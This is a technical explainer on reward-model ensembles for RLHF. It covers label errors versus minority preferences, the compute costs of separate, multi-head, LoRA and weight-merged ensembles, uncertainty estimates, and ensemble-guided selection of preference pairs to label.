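Suppose a quarter of the labels favour a short answer over a long one. Agreement among the models can't show whether everyone prefers the long answer and annotators made mistakes 25% of the time, or a quarter of people prefer the short one. The labels look the same in both cases, so the mean gap between the answers' scores and its standard deviation across models are also the same, however many models the ensemble has.

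Even the first signal is weaker in practice, because most ensembles train every member on the same sample. All ten of Wang and colleagues' models learned from the same examples, so if the only 25 examples of some kind of pair were unrepresentative, all ten models learned from those 25.

How a developer measures the spread also matters. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) reports that ten small scoring layers, trained on the same data and attached to one shared model, scored the same response differently, with a variance between 3 and 14. Identical training can therefore produce very different scores, but the variance may overstate the disagreement about labels, because an offset that raises both responses' scores equally cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. Eisenstein and colleagues dealt with such offsets by adding a small training penalty that pulls the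 two scores of each pair towards a sum of zero.

| What lies behind the label | Mean gap | Standard deviation | How to find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too few similar examples | Unreliable | High if members train on different samples | Label more pairs of that kind |
| An isolated slip | Opposes the label | Usually low | Ask a second annotator |
| A mistake most annotators make | Supports the label | Usually low | Compare with an outside standard |
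| A minority taste | Opposes the label | Usually low | Ask several people, more than once |

Asking the same people to label a pair again helps distinguish mistakes from differences in taste. If everyone prefers the long answer but independently mislabels 25% of the time, two labels agree 62.5% of the time, whether they come from the same person or different people. If instead 75% of people prefer the long answer, 25% prefer the short one, and nobody makes mistakes, different people still agree 62.5% of the time, but each person always repeats their own choice. Real data probably lies between these cases. In the small three-day repeat test described earlier, people matched their own choices only 68% of the time, so a single dissenting label is weak evidence of a settled minority view.

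### When consensus removes a minority

Suppose that 750 of 1,000 such pairs are labelled in favour of the long answer and 250 in favour of the short one. The ensemble gives each of the 250 a gap of −1.1. If the mean gaps in the dialogue data that Wang and colleagues corrected were about normally distributed, the lowest 10% were those below roughly −0.9. Their rule would therefore flip all 250 labels, and the corrected data would favour the long answer in all 1,000 pairs. This would repair the 250 labels if they were slips, but if they were sincere, it would remove the preferences of a quarter of the population from the dataset.

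By the same calculation, a gap of −0.9 corresponds to a minority of about 29%. If the gaps matched the vote shares, the rule would flip the labels of smaller minorities and keep those of larger ones. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that they often don't match. If a model is 80% confident about a pair that divides people almost evenly, its gap is about 1.4, and the rule would flip the labels of nearly half the annotators.

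Soft labels do less damage. The label σ(μ), where μ is the mean gap, gives the long answer a probability of 0.75 in all 1,000 pairs, which preserves the split. However, policy training may still remove it. With a KL penalty of strength β, the best policy multiplies the starting odds of the long answer over the short one by exp(1.1/β). For β = 1 that is a factor of 3, which matches the 75–25 split if both answers were equally likely to begin with. For β = 0.1, a weaker penalty, the factor is about 59,000, so users who prefer short answers will almost never get one, even with soft labels.

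### An ensemble trained to match the votes

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* uses disagreement among models to represent disagreement among people. An ensemble is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of responses, the weighted share of its members that prefer one response equals the share of people who do. The members' weights add up to one. The researchers measure the error as the average squared difference between the two shares.

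The training procedure adds one model at a time.

1. Train the first reward model on the recorded vote shares.
2. For every pair, subtract the ensemble's current share from the human share. The result is the residual.
3. Train the next model to fit the residuals, leaving the earlier models unchanged.
4. Choose new weights for all the models so that the combined votes fit the human votes as closely as possible, and return to step 2.

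Suppose 60% of people prefer response A on one pair, everyone prefers A on another, and the first model picks A both times. The residuals are −0.4 and 0. If the responses appear in random order during training, the second model's loss is lowest when it gives A a probability of 0.5 plus the residual, which is 0.1 on the contested pair and 0.5 on the unanimous one. The second model therefore learns to disagree with the first where people are divided, but not where they agree.

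Two models with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 can match a 60–40 split exactly, but they can't also match a 75–25 split, because their votes can add up only to 0, 0.4, 0.6 or 1. Three models with weights of 0.60, 0.25 and 0.15 can match both. In general, the number of models needed grows slowly. One way to build an ensemble is to draw k people at random and give each a reward function that reproduces their preferences. If a share p of the population prefers A, the share in the sample has variance p(1 − p)/k, which is at most 1/(4k). Some ensemble of k members must therefore have an average squared error of at most 1/(4k), or about 0.03 for eight members. The proof shows that such an ensemble exists but not how to train it, and the paper also proves that finding a perfectly calibrated one is computationally intractable in general.

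The researchers trained ensembles of eight 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 models on four datasets that record several votes per pair. Three contain human votes, averaging 3.5 to 7.6 annotators per pair, and the fourth contains votes from ten reward models. On prompts held out from training, two to four models were enough to achieve a lower error than any single model could by picking winners. Improvement tapered off at around six models.

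This comparison is less demanding than it sounds, because a single model can also report a probability through the sigmoid, and one trained on vote shares could in principle predict 0.6 for a 60–40 split. The results therefore do not show that several models make better soft labels than one. Having several models helps later, when a developer trains a separate policy on each reward model. The system can then show users a range of answers, let them choose the policy that suits them, or sample policies in proportion to their weights.

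The members do not correspond to identifiable groups of people. If voters split evenly on each of two pairs, they may form two camps that disagree on both, or four equal groups, one for each combination of views. The vote shares are the same either way. The researchers also warn against calibrating to public opinion on some sensitive subjects, where a neutral answer or a refusal may be better.

The method needs several votes for each pair. In a dataset like HH-RLHF, every recorded vote share is 0 or 1, so the method would treat each annotator's choice as a unanimous vote, and later models would use their capacity to fit annotators' mistakes and minority preferences.

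## What an ensemble costs, and versions that share one network

Extra reward models help only if they make different mistakes, but each one takes compute to train and run whether it helps or not. Most ways of saving that compute make the models share part of their network, which tends to make their mistakes more alike. Whether the saving justifies more similar mistakes depends on how much compute fully separate models would take.

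### The bill for relabelling a dataset

A common rule of thumb estimates compute by counting arithmetic operations. A network with N parameters uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition per token (a word or part of a word), so scoring D tokens takes about 2ND operations. Training also works backwards through the network to find how each parameter should change. This takes about 4ND more operations, so one training pass through the data takes about 6ND. The rule omits the operations that relate tokens to one another, which add only about 1% when a 7-billion-parameter model processes 500 tokens.

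To correct a dataset as Wang and colleagues did, a developer trains M reward models, scores every pair with each of them, and then trains a final reward model on the corrected labels. The total is

6MND + 2MND + 6ND = (8M + 6)ND

Training one reward model on the original labels takes 6ND, so relabelling multiplies the compute by (8M + 6)/6.

| Models used to relabel | Compute, relative to one ordinary reward model |
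|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 5.0 |
| 5 | 7.7 |
| 10 | 14.3 |

Fourteen times as much compute is still modest, because training one reward model takes so little. Suppose the models have 7 billion parameters and the dataset has 160,000 pairs, with 500 tokens per response including its prompt. One training run then processes 160 million tokens and takes 6.7 × 10¹⁸ operations. Nvidia's A100, a widely used data-centre chip, can perform up to 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second. At 40% of that speed, the run takes about 15 hours on one chip. Ten extra models add 150 hours of training and 50 hours of scoring. If an A100 costs $2 an hour to rent, the whole correction costs about $400.

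For one measurement of best-of-n sampling, Coste and colleagues generated 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts and scored them all, which took about 700 A100 hours. That is more than three times the compute of this relabelling job, even though their policy had only 1.4 billion parameters.

The estimate assumes a single pass through the data. Coste and colleagues trained each reward model for five passes, which would raise the extra time for ten models to about 800 hours.

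### When the bill becomes large

The compute needed grows in proportion to model size. Ten extra 70-billion-parameter models would take about 2,000 A100 hours, and each would need at least two chips just to hold its weights.

Compute use can also grow in online RLHF, where developers periodically retrain the reward model on newly collected labels. If each of ten rounds adds 160,000 pairs and the developer retrains all ten models on everything collected so far, the last round takes ten times as long as the first. All ten rounds take 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55 times as long as the first, or about 11,000 hours. Keeping the old ensemble and using it only to score each new batch would take 50 hours per round. The models would then judge labels they had not trained on, which avoids memorisation, but the responses would become less and less like the ones they learned from.

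Pretraining a 7-billion-parameter model on 2 trillion tokens takes 12,500 times as many operations as the fine-tuning run above, or about 187,000 A100 hours. Pretraining five separately would take over 900,000 hours. The extra variety that Eisenstein and colleagues obtained from separate pretraining is therefore practical mainly for developers who can start from models already pretrained by other organisations.

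Finally, the ensemble may have to score responses while a policy trains. For each token in a response, a policy with N parameters needs about 2N operations to generate it and 6N to train on it. The frozen copy used for the KL penalty needs 2N, and PPO usually also trains a network that predicts the reward, which needs another 8N. One reward model of the same size brings the total from 18N to 20N, and five bring it to 28N, 40% more than with one. The increase in running time is probably smaller, because generating tokens one at a time takes more time per operation than scoring them.

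Memory is the harder limit. The policy produces new responses at every step, so all the reward models must stay loaded to score them. At two bytes per parameter, each 7-billion-parameter model occupies 14 GB, five occupy 70 GB and ten occupy 140 GB. An A100 GPU has 40 or 80 GB, and training the policy alone takes more than 100 GB.

### Why researchers disagree about the cost

Coste and colleagues call fine-tuning several copies of a reward model "relatively inexpensive" compared with using a larger reward model, the other known way to reduce overoptimisation. The larger model has to be pretrained, whereas extra copies need only fine-tuning. The reward models in their study were also small, with at most 1.3 billion parameters.

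*Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) calls full ensembles "infeasible for sufficiently large models" because of the memory needed to keep every member loaded during reinforcement learning. *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble* reports that this limit prevented running PPO with just three 7-billion-parameter reward models. "Infeasible" is accurate for a team with a fixed number of chips but too strong for a company that can add more.

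*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) also calls the overhead prohibitive for language models in online RLHF. It cites Coste and colleagues in support, although they concluded nearly the opposite.

When a ten-model ensemble only labels a fixed dataset, it needs no more peak memory than a single model, because a developer can load one model, score all 320,000 responses, save the scores and load the next. If ten machines are available, each can train and run one model without communicating with the others, and the job takes a tenth of the time. The 3.2 million saved scores fit in about 13 MB, and the developer can use them to try different thresholds, soft labels and margins without running the reward models again.

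For labelling, "relatively inexpensive" is the better description. Researchers designed most of the lower-compute ensembles for reinforcement learning, and some save little compute when used to label a dataset once.

### Several heads on one network

Ahmed and colleagues give a single network several output heads. A reward model turns a response into a list of numbers, its embedding z. A linear head then multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results to get the score, w · z. They used a 1.3-billion-parameter model from Meta's OPT family, whose embedding has 2,048 numbers. Three heads have about 6,000 weights in total, whereas two more copies of the network would add 2.6 billion.

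The team trained a reward model on data with 25% label noise. The model had three heads that all updated one shared network, and the lowest of their three scores served as the reward. The team ran PPO for 15 passes through its prompts, long enough to cause overoptimisation, and measured quality with a 6.7-billion-parameter gold reward model. With an ordinary reward model, the gold score rose and then fell. The three heads prevented most of this fall and reached about the same gold score as three separate models, averaged over three runs.

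The shared network also needed less training. It took one pass through the data, while the three separate models took three each, nine in all. When each separate model got only one pass, the ensemble failed to prevent overoptimisation. Ahmed and colleagues only conjecture about why, and they don't report measured times or memory use.

The comparison may also understate how well separate models can perform. The team used three because they understood Coste and colleagues to have found no gain from a fourth or fifth, but that study's experiments showed a noticeable difference between three members and four.

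Taking the lowest score is essential to this design, because averaging linear heads does nothing that a single head could not do. Suppose a response has the embedding (2, 1) and three heads have these weights:

| Head | Weights | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.5, 0.2) | 1.2 |
| 2 | (0.3, 0.4) | 1.0 |
| 3 | (0.1, 0.6) | 0.8 |
| Mean | (0.3, 0.4) | 1.0 |

For every response, the mean of the heads' scores equals the score from a single head with the mean weights. A multi-head model that averages its scores is therefore an ordinary reward model once training ends. Any advantage must come from training, for example because averaging several random starting points removes some of their randomness.

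For labelling, the mean gap is usually the right quantity to use, and the lowest score tends to do worse. The mean gap of linear heads is the gap of one reward model, though the heads can still supply a standard deviation.

### LoRA adapters

*Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble* compares linear heads and separate models with an intermediate design. In that design, each ensemble member has its own head and its own adapter, a small set of extra weights that modifies the shared network. The adapters use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves a large weight matrix unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices to it. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million weights, while thin matrices of 4,096 × 8 and 8 × 4,096 have about 66,000 in total, or 0.4% as many.

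If the network has B parameters, each head L and each adapter A, then k members need the following numbers of parameters.

| Ensemble | Parameters |
|---|---|
| Separate models | k(B + L) |
| Linear heads | B + kL |
| LoRA adapters | B + kL + kA |

If B is 7 billion, three separate models have 21 billion parameters in total, while each of the two shared designs has slightly more than 7 billion.

Adapters alone did not work well, because the starting network had learned to follow instructions rather than predict preferences. So the team first trained the whole network with three heads on one set of preference labels. They then froze the network and trained the adapters and heads on a second set, which contained human preferences.

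GPT-4 judged the responses, and all the ensembles did better than a single reward model. In best-of-n sampling with up to 200 responses, the LoRA ensemble and the separate models did best. In PPO, which the team could not run with separate models, the LoRA ensemble beat the linear heads.

On the multi-turn benchmark MT-Bench, policies trained with the LoRA ensemble scored 4.35 out of 10 and those trained with linear heads scored 4.20. The reported margins are ±0.12 and ±0.10, so if these are standard errors, the difference is only about one standard error. The same table lists a score of 4.16 for the ensemble of separate models. That figure is best ignored, because the table covers policies trained with PPO, and the team reports being unable to run PPO with that ensemble.

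The LoRA ensemble was also the only model trained first on the noisier set and then on the human preferences alone, so part of its lead could come from that order rather than from greater variety among its members. Testing a single LoRA adapter trained in the same two stages would have separated the two effects.

LoRA saves much more memory than computation. Ordinary training stores each weight with its gradient and the optimiser's running averages, which takes about 16 bytes per parameter, or 112 GB for a 7-billion-parameter model. With LoRA, the frozen network takes 14 GB, and the adapter's weights, gradients and running averages take less than 1 GB, not counting intermediate results. But every token still passes through the whole network, and the error signal travels back through it. LoRA skips only the gradient calculations for the frozen weights, which cuts training from 6ND operations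 to about 4ND. It saves no computation in scoring, because each adapter changes the network's internal calculations and so needs its own run.

### Averaging the weights

WARM, the method Ramé and colleagues used, averages the weights of separately trained reward models into one network of the original size. Training the M models takes as long as it does for any other ensemble, but the merged network scores responses as fast as a single model and uses the same amount of memory.

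Averaging weights works when the models are fine-tuned from the same pretrained network, because their weights stay close enough together. Two networks trained from scratch can store the same feature in different places, so averaging their weights would mix unrelated quantities. Ramé and colleagues found that a merged model's accuracy was at least the average accuracy of the two models that went into it. They also gave every model the same initial head, which they trained before the rest of the network so that the models would not drift apart at the start.

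The models still need to differ, so the team varied the data order, starting checkpoint, learning rate and dropout rate. Developers often make several runs like these anyway to find good settings, so they can build the ensemble from those runs, whether they average the weights or the scores.

Merging checkpoints from a single reward-model run took even less compute but gave lower accuracy. Early checkpoints were individually worse, and later ones were too similar to each other. Fisch and colleagues also saw no gain from an ensemble of checkpoints.

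#### The test with swapped labels

Merging also reduces memorisation of wrong labels, which matters especially for labelling. Ramé and colleagues compared merging with score averaging on four kinds of data, with 25% of the training labels swapped.

| Data | Merged weights compared with averaged scores |
|---|---|
| Training pairs with swapped labels | Agreed with the wrong labels less often |
| Training pairs with correct labels | Slightly less accurate |
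| Validation pairs | Similar or slightly better |
| Summaries from other language models | More accurate |

A simplified network shows why this might happen. Its first layer detects features and its second layer gives each feature a weight. Suppose only one of two models has learned a feature that helps it memorise a wrong label. Averaging their scores halves the feature's influence, while averaging their weights cuts it to a quarter, because it halves both the detector and the weight the second layer gives it. With many models, a feature that each run learns with probability p keeps a share p of its influence when the scores are averaged and p² when the weights are.

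A feature that one run out of five learns therefore keeps 20% of its influence when the models' predictions are averaged and 4% when their weights are merged. A feature that every run learns keeps all of its influence either way. Merging thus suppresses features that few runs learn, including the occasional useful one, but doesn't correct mistakes that all the runs share. Ramé and colleagues give the example that if every model relies on the length of a summary, the merged model will too.

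The effect was also small. Merging reduced agreement with swapped labels by up to about six percentage points across the model pairs tested. Scoring each preference pair with models that were not trained on it is a more complete remedy.

#### Results in policy training

A policy trained with a reward model merged from six others beat one trained with the best single reward model in 79.4% of comparisons. A large Google language model judged the comparisons and had also produced the preference labels for training the reward models. The win rate therefore reflects how well the policy matched that language model's preferences, which may differ from people's.

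The 79.4% figure also compares six merged models with one model, so it doesn't show that merging is better than averaging scores. Merging two models did beat averaging the scores of two, but because of compute limits, the team didn't test averaging with more than two.

Unlike averaging scores, merging cannot combine models with different architectures or pretraining, and it produces a single score, so there is no disagreement to measure. A developer labelling data can still measure disagreement by also scoring the data with the separate models, but this gives up the compute that merging saves on scoring.

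### What each design saves when labelling

The table gives the total for each design, calculated with the formula from the start of the section. The totals assume one pass through the data for every stage of training and include the final reward model. Operations are in multiples of ND.

| Design | Training the ensemble | Scoring | Total with 5 members, relative to one model | Total with 10 members, relative to one model |
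|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate models | 6M | 2M | 7.7 | 14.3 |
| LoRA adapters | 6 + 4M | 2M | 7.0 | 12.0 |
| Merged weights | 6M | 2 | 6.3 | 11.3 |
| Heads on a network trained with them | 6 | 2 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Heads on a frozen network | 0 | 2 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

LoRA and merging reduce the compute needed to label with ten models by only a sixth to a fifth, because most of it goes to training. Both help far more in reinforcement learning, where memory matters and scoring continues throughout the run. Only the multi-head designs, which share the most of the network, need much less compute for labelling.

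Eisenstein and colleagues' agreement rates imply that about 10% of the variance in score gaps comes from the fine-tuning run. Averaging five separate models would therefore remove about 8% of the total variance. If heads on a shared network account for only a fifth of the variance between fine-tuning runs, averaging five heads would remove about 1.6%. No one has measured that fraction for labelling, but the heads cannot vary more than separately fine-tuned models do unless the developer deliberately trains them differently.

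### Heads on a frozen network

The design in the table that uses the least compute leaves the network unchanged and trains only the heads. The developer runs each response through the network once and saves its embedding. Training another head on the saved embeddings then takes almost no compute. Embeddings of 4,096 numbers for 320,000 responses take up about 2.6 GB.

*RewardUQ* (2026), from researchers at ETH Zurich, compares this design with several others. Its heads are small neural networks, so averaging their outputs is not equivalent to using one head with averaged weights, as it would be with linear heads. The team also tested LoRA ensembles, a policy with dropout before its final layer, and a linear head with a mathematical estimate of its uncertainty. They trained these on three preference datasets of 62,000 to 273,000 pairs each and tested them on RewardBench. The designs with a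 frozen base network used models with up to 32 billion parameters, but the LoRA and dropout models had at most 4 billion because they needed more compute.

Heads trained on the same embeddings and labels can end up almost identical. For a linear head with a small penalty on large weights, the training loss has only one lowest point, so training eventually reaches the same weights from every random start. *RewardUQ* instead uses a penalty that pulls each head towards its own random starting weights. The heads all still follow strong evidence in the data, but where there is little evidence they stay near their different starting points and disagree. A second penalty, which Eisenstein and colleagues also used, keeps scores centred on zero.

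The mathematical alternative estimates what an unlimited number of linear heads would do without training them. Its uncertainty about a response with embedding z is

u = √(zᵀH⁻¹z)

where the matrix H records how much evidence the training pairs contain about each combination of features. Suppose responses have two features. In 99 training pairs, the responses differ by 1 in the first feature and not at all in the second. With a small constant of 1 added to each, the evidence is 100 for the first feature and 1 for the second. A response with the embedding (1, 0) then has an uncertainty of √(1/100) = 0.1, and one with (0, 1) has an uncertainty of 1.

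The mathematical estimate did best in most settings, but the ensemble of heads beat it on UltraFeedback. The choice of starting network mattered more than the choice of method. Frozen designs did much better with a reward model trained on about 26 million preference pairs than with a general language model. With a general model, LoRA and dropout did better than frozen designs because they could adapt the rest of the network.

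The score behind this ranking is a questionable guide for labelling. It counts a prediction as confident if the uncertainty ranges of the two responses do not overlap, rewards confident correct predictions and penalises confident wrong ones:

C₁ / (T + 0.2F) − C₂ / (F + 0.2T)

T and F are the numbers of right and wrong predictions, and C₁ and C₂ are the numbers of confident predictions among them. A model that gets 80 of 100 pairs right, and is confident about 40 of those and 2 of the wrong ones, scores 0.42. A model with the same accuracy that is confident about every pair scores 0.40, so the measure barely distinguishes a model with useful uncertainty from one with none. But the team first discarded settings with poorly calibrated probabilities, which limits this problem.

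The overlap test also treats the two responses separately, so it can classify heads as disagreeing when their scores differ only by an offset that is the same for both responses and therefore cancels in the score gap.

A linear head on a frozen network should be less prone than a full network to repeating the errors in its own training data, because its 4,096 weights cannot memorise 160,000 arbitrary labels. *RewardUQ* did not test this advantage for labelling. But every head receives only the network's embedding of a response, so all the heads share any bias the network learned from the 26 million pairs it was trained on earlier.

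### One model in place of several

Some newer methods estimate uncertainty, as an ensemble does, but with only one model. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* trains a single reward model to predict several quantiles of the reward, which are values the reward has a given chance of falling below. The median is the score, and the distance between a low and a high quantile measures the uncertainty. A calibration step theoretically guarantees how often the reward falls between those two quantiles.

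This takes far less memory than several models and may help a policy avoid responses that the reward model cannot score reliably. The width of the range could also help identify labels to leave alone. But the median still has the full error of a single model, because there are no other models to average it with.

*PrefMoE* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) keeps several scoring modules but makes them specialise. Its experiments use simulated robots, and annotators compare short recordings of movement instead of text. The four modules, called experts, share the layers that process each recording. A small router sets the experts' weights for each recording, and the reward is the weighted average of their scores. One expert can therefore count for more when balance matters and another when speed does.

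During training, the router can easily learn to give all the weight to one expert, which defeats the purpose of this design. When Yuan and colleagues left out the term that prevents this, the router settled on a single expert within 1,000 passes through the data. The term is the sum of the squared differences between each expert's average weight and an equal share. With four experts, it is zero if they are used equally and 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75 if one expert gets all the weight.

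With labels from 100 crowd workers, the average score of the trained robots on six movement tasks rose from 77.4 with one expert to 84.3 with four. The second expert added 4.2 points and the next two added 2.7 together. Label errors also hurt the four-expert model less: its score fell by about 3.4 points for each additional 10% of labels that the team flipped, compared with 6.8 for the single expert. However, adding experts also added parameters, so some of the gain may come from the larger model.

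The benefit depended on how varied the annotators were. With labels from only ten workers, the difference between one expert and four was negligible. On a door-opening task where the annotators mostly agreed about what mattered, the single expert succeeded 80.8% of the time, compared with 74.7% for the four experts.

Varied annotators made the experts more useful, but the router's input includes only the recording, not the annotator's identity. The model can therefore score different movements by different standards, but it produces the same score gap for a pair even when two people disagree about it.

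## Small ensembles that choose which pairs to label

Heads on a frozen network take so little compute that a developer can also use them before any labels exist. The heads score a large pool of unlabelled pairs, and the developer sends only the most informative ones to a person or a strong model. This is a form of active learning. It aims to produce a better dataset from the same number of labels, or an equally good one from fewer, rather than to correct wrong labels.

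### The variance rule

The usual rule selects the pairs on which the members' predictions vary most. Each member turns the difference between its scores for the two responses into a probability that the first is better, and the developer computes the variance of these probabilities across members. Here are three invented pairs, with the predictions of three models.

| Pair | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Mean | Variance |
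|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear winner | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.0003 |
| Near-tie | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.0003 |
| Unfamiliar | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.107 |

The rule selects the unfamiliar pair. Both this pair and the near-tie have a mean of 0.50, so the mean alone can't distinguish them. The models' predictions conflict on the unfamiliar pair, so a label is evidence about which model is closer to the truth. On the near-tie, every model predicts 0.50, so a label wouldn't favor any of them. Statisticians call uncertainty that comes from a lack of data epistemic, and randomness that more data would not remove aleatoric.

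An epistemic neural network is designed to estimate epistemic uncertainty. It takes an extra input, called an index, and its predictions should change with the index only where data are scarce. In the systems described here, the index selects one head from an ensemble.

### Robots, games and summaries

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used the variance rule in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* to train simulated robots and Atari-playing agents. People watched pairs of clips lasting one or two seconds and picked the better clip in each pair. The team trained three reward models, each on its own random resample of the labels, and had people compare the roughly one in ten candidate pairs on which the models' predictions varied most. They also tried random selection, with 700 simulated labels per robot task and 5,500 per game. They call the variance rule "a crude approximation"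 and report that it made performance worse in some tasks.

Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, say that about three quarters of those tasks benefited, but they found no benefit when they applied the rule to language models. They used the TL;DR summaries and reward models with 417 million parameters. At each step they drew 16 pairs at random and revealed the human label of the pair with the highest variance, until they had 4,096 labels. Over five runs, the resulting reward models were not significantly more accurate than models trained on randomly chosen pairs. Picking the pair with a prediction closest to 50% did no better.

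To find out why, Gleave and Irving trained an "oracle" on the full dataset and drew new labels from its predicted probabilities, so they knew the correct probability for every pair. They compared the ensemble's variance on each pair with its error. The rank correlation was 0.25 with three members and 0.36 with 42, so even the largest ensemble's disagreement explained only about 13% of the variation in error.

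They suspect that the members were too similar because all of them started from the same pretrained model. Eisenstein and colleagues later found that separately pretrained reward models disagree more often, which fits this explanation. Selection may also be able to do more than the test showed, because the pool contained only existing pairs of summaries, and newly generated pairs might have been more informative.

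### ActiveUltraFeedback

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) compared several selection rules on about 61,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, processed in batches of 64.

1. Thirty open-weight language models, with 0.5 to 671 billion parameters, each answer the prompt.
2. The ensemble gives every response a mean score and a standard deviation.
3. A selection rule picks two of the 30 responses.
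4. A judge model scores both, and the resulting label joins the dataset.
5. The heads train on the labels collected so far, and the next batch begins.

The team then used each finished dataset to train an 8-billion-parameter policy with DPO and, separately, a new reward model. They did not use the ensemble in this training, so it affected the results only through its choice of pairs.

The ensemble has 20 heads, each a small network with two layers of 128 units. They share a frozen 4-billion-parameter reward model from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series. For head k, the loss on a labelled pair is

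loss = −log σ(r⁺ − r⁻) + γ(r⁺ + r⁻)² + ζ‖φ − φ₀‖²

where r⁺ and r⁻ are the head's scores for the chosen and rejected responses, φ is its list of weights and φ₀ is the random list it started from. As in *RewardUQ*, the γ term keeps scores centred on zero, and the ζ term stops the heads from collapsing into one.

A head with a single weight w shows how the ζ term works. Suppose the labels contribute a loss of c(w − 0.5)², where c grows with the number of relevant labels. With ζ = 1, a head that starts at w₀ settles at (0.5c + w₀)/(c + 1). Two heads that start at −1 and +1 settle at −0.25 and 0.75 when c = 1, but at 0.485 and 0.505 when c = 99, so their disagreement shrinks with more labels. With ζ = 0, both would settle at 0.5 however few labels there were, and the ensemble would appear certain from the start. The team reduces ζ after every batch because the heads are most likely to collapse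 early in training.

The judge is Qwen3 235B, a large open-weight model. It rates each response from 1 to 5 for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and instruction following. Each rating is an average of the five digits, weighted by the probability the judge assigns to each, so 60% on 4 and 40% on 5 gives 4.4. These weighted ratings eliminated ties and reproduced 76.7% of UltraFeedback's original preferences, compared with 75.4% for whole-number ratings. Letting the judge reason first lowered the figure to 73.5%, because it then put almost all its probability on one digit. In a separate test, the judge agreed with human annotators on 62.7% of comparisons.

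### What each rule selects

The uncertainty-based rules give each response a range of plausible scores, from β standard deviations below its mean score to β above it. The example below uses five invented responses and β = 1.

| Response | Mean | Standard deviation | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 0.2 | 2.8 to 3.2 |
| B | 2.8 | 0.2 | 2.6 to 3.0 |
| C | 0.5 | 1.0 | −0.5 to 1.5 |
| D | 0.0 | 1.0 | −1.0 to 1.0 |
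| E | −2.0 | 0.2 | −2.2 to −1.8 |

- InfoMax, a close relative of the variance rule, selects the pair with the widest range of preference probabilities. It picks C and D, since the probability that C is better could be anywhere from 0.18 to 0.92.
- Double Thompson sampling draws a random score from each range and takes the highest, then draws again until a different response comes out on top. It picks A and B.
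- Double reversed Thompson sampling (DRTS), one of the team's two new rules, takes the highest response from one draw and the lowest from another. It picks E and either A or B.
- DeltaUCB, the other new rule, selects the pair with the largest gap that the ranges allow. It picks A and E.

The team also tested rules that don't use the ensemble. UltraFeedback's standard rule has a judge rate four random responses and pairs the best with one of the other three. Another rule, which takes more compute, has the judge rate all 30 and pairs the best with the worst. The simplest rule uses no judge and always treats the answer from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model as better than the answer from a 0.6-billion-parameter one.

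The table shows the judge's average ratings of the selected responses and the improvement after training. The policy gain is averaged over four benchmarks, on which the starting model scored 0.506. The reward-model gain is measured on RewardBench 2, where the starting score was 0.290.

| Rule | Responses rated per prompt | Chosen | Rejected | Policy gain | Reward-model gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
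| Random | 2 | 4.52 | 3.56 | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| UltraFeedback's standard rule | 4 | 4.75 | 3.81 | 0.036 | 0.287 |
| Best and worst of 30 | 30 | 4.93 | 1.61 | 0.111 | 0.318 |
| InfoMax | 2 | 3.67 | 3.16 | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 2 | 4.86 | 4.58 | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| DRTS | 2 | 4.75 | 1.97 | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | 2 | 4.71 | 2.11 | 0.120 | 0.339 |
| Large and small Qwen | 0 | 4.55 | 2.92 | 0.137 | 0.100 |

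The rules that favor large gaps produced far better policies than random selection. DRTS and DeltaUCB produced better policies with 5,000 to 10,000 pairs than random selection or UltraFeedback's standard rule did with 60,000, so they needed at most a sixth as many labels. More than half of DRTS's lead over random selection comes from one benchmark, AlpacaEval 2.

Selecting pairs for uncertainty alone produced worse policies than selecting them at random. InfoMax more often selected responses from small, older models, whose answers vary most in quality, so even the preferred responses in its pairs were mediocre, and DPO trained the policy to prefer them. Double Thompson sampling found excellent responses but paired them with others almost as good, which left the policy little to learn from.

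The benefit for reward models is much less certain. Selection needed about 40,000 pairs to match the full dataset, only a third fewer than it contains. When Melikidze and colleagues repeated the selection and training with five random seeds, the average reward-model gains were 0.277 for DRTS and 0.282 for DeltaUCB, almost the same as random selection's 0.278 in the main table. Different settings may partly explain the drop, since the team tuned the ensemble separately for policies and reward models. The average policy gains also fell, to 0.114 and 0.101, but were still more than twice those of random selection.

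The ensemble's own contribution is also unclear. Pairing the judge's best and worst responses uses no uncertainty estimates, yet its policy gain of 0.111 is close to the five-seed averages. The team did not test the obvious intermediate option of pairing the highest and lowest responses according to one ordinary reward model. The dataset from the two Qwen models produced the best policy without any ensemble or labels, but it trained a poor reward model and did much worse when the team replaced DPO with other training methods. Most of the policy gain may therefore come from pairing strong responses with weak ones, however they are identified.

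### Selection from a policy's own responses

The variance rule did work in *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026). For each prompt, a 9-billion-parameter policy wrote 16 responses, and an ensemble of 100 heads selected the pair on which its predictions varied most. When the prompt asked for the sentiment of a comment about water-rich foods, the selected pair was "positive" and "Neutral". The pair with the lowest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which an annotator could not usefully compare because they give the same answer.

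A larger reward model, trained on human feedback, provided the labels in place of human annotators. With fewer than 20,000 of these labels, the policy matched one trained on 200,000 labels for responses from the starting model. Part of this gain came from updating the policy and reward model after every 64 labels, which also helped a great deal when the team chose pairs at random.

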